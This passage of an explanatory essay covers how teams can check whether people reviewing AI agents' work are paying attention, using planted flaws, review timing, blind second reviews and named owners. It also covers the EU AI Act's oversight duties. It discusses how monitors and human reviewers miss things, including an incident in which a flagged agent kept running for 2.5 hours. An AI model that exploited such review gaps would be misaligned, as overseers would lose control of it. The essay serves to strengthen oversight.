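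Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They answer the argument that better tools will solve the problem by saying that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The extra confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured is consistent with this. But Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people still exercise judgement when the question seems worth their attention.

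### Planted cases with known answers

Airports test screeners' attention during real work. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the item, then immediately gives the screener feedback. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added an item to the images of about 2.9% of bags.

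The scores predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. However, the scores overstate real detection, because screeners caught 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projected ones.

Comparing individuals takes many tests. Each screener needed about 100 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. Decisions that affect individuals require a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. At the airport's rate, an engineer who decides on 30 changes a day would see about one planted change a day, so she would need more than five months to complete 100 tests.

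Detecting someone who isn't reading takes far fewer planted changes. Suppose the team plants ten equally difficult flawed changes and expects the engineer to catch at least six. An engineer who normally catches 90% would fall short less than 0.2% of the time, and one who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would pass less than 0.1% of the time. As with the test items for the reviewing model, the team needs to plant sound changes as well as flawed ones.

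It is less clear whether planting cases makes people more attentive. The airport's detection rate rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the images. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after feedback, but by then they had also had more practice.

Unrealistic cases can distort the scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one projected image in six looked artificial. The effect was modest. They estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of items instead of 11.7% if the projected items had always lined up naturally with the rest of the bag. Planted code could have similar giveaways, such as an unfamiliar author. Someone also has to write believable flaws, the engineer has to spend time reviewing them, and the release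 software has to block any she approves.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such tests for the staff who check AI companies' internal agents. The tests would measure the share of planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no AI company has published a comparable test of these reviewers. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week, so a team that tried to read them all would have little time for each.

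### Timing, second opinions and named owners

An easier check compares the time spent on each change with its length. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise as the work becomes more complex. If the engineer spends 40 seconds on a 10-line change and 40 seconds on an 800-line one, she probably isn't reading the long one. They also suggest tracking whether she disagrees with the agent less often over time, an idea they take from a 2017 study of alert fatigue among clinicians.

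Logs already contain these times, so collecting them takes little work. The bigger drawback is that the team is monitoring its own staff, and managers may use the data to judge staff performance. The engineer can also make the measure unreliable by leaving a change open while she does something else.

The evidence on timing is mixed too. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the code. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, participants using the standard display averaged 252 seconds when they accepted a wrong answer and 208 when they accepted a right one. A reviewer may take a long time because she is confused, or finish quickly because she knows the code well. Timing is therefore better for choosing which decisions to recheck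 than for judging the person who made them.

For the rechecks, the team could give one change in ten to a second engineer who can't see the first verdict. This adds about 10% to the reviewing work. The share of verdicts that match can be very misleading when nearly all of them are approvals. If two people each approve 97% of changes at random, they agree 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

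κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For these two random approvers, kappa is zero on average. It can vary widely in small samples when rejections are rare, and even a high value doesn't rule out a blind spot that both engineers share. Careful reviewers can also disagree, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's standards for a correct answer differed and changed as they worked. If a queue is stuck and a second engineer would approve the changes that the first keeps returning, the team should look at the criteria before blaming the agent.

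Every escalated change should also have a named owner, with a deadline and a deputy for when the owner is away. This requires a rota and interrupts people's other work. It can also falsely reassure people, because a name in a record doesn't show that anyone has acted. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another 2.5 hours. The time to first review would have looked good despite the delay. They propose measuring the whole interval from the agent's action to the fix.

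Even with a named owner, the review needs planted cases, because the owner can meet every deadline by approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. For the refund team, this rules out the engineer whose project is waiting for the change.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard that output.

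None of these duties sets a deadline for a decision. An engineer who can stop an agent but keeps asking for more information still has the ability to intervene in time, so a team that wants timely decisions has to set its own deadline. The duties also don't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a new date of 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that only edits a shop's refund code would probably fall into neither group.
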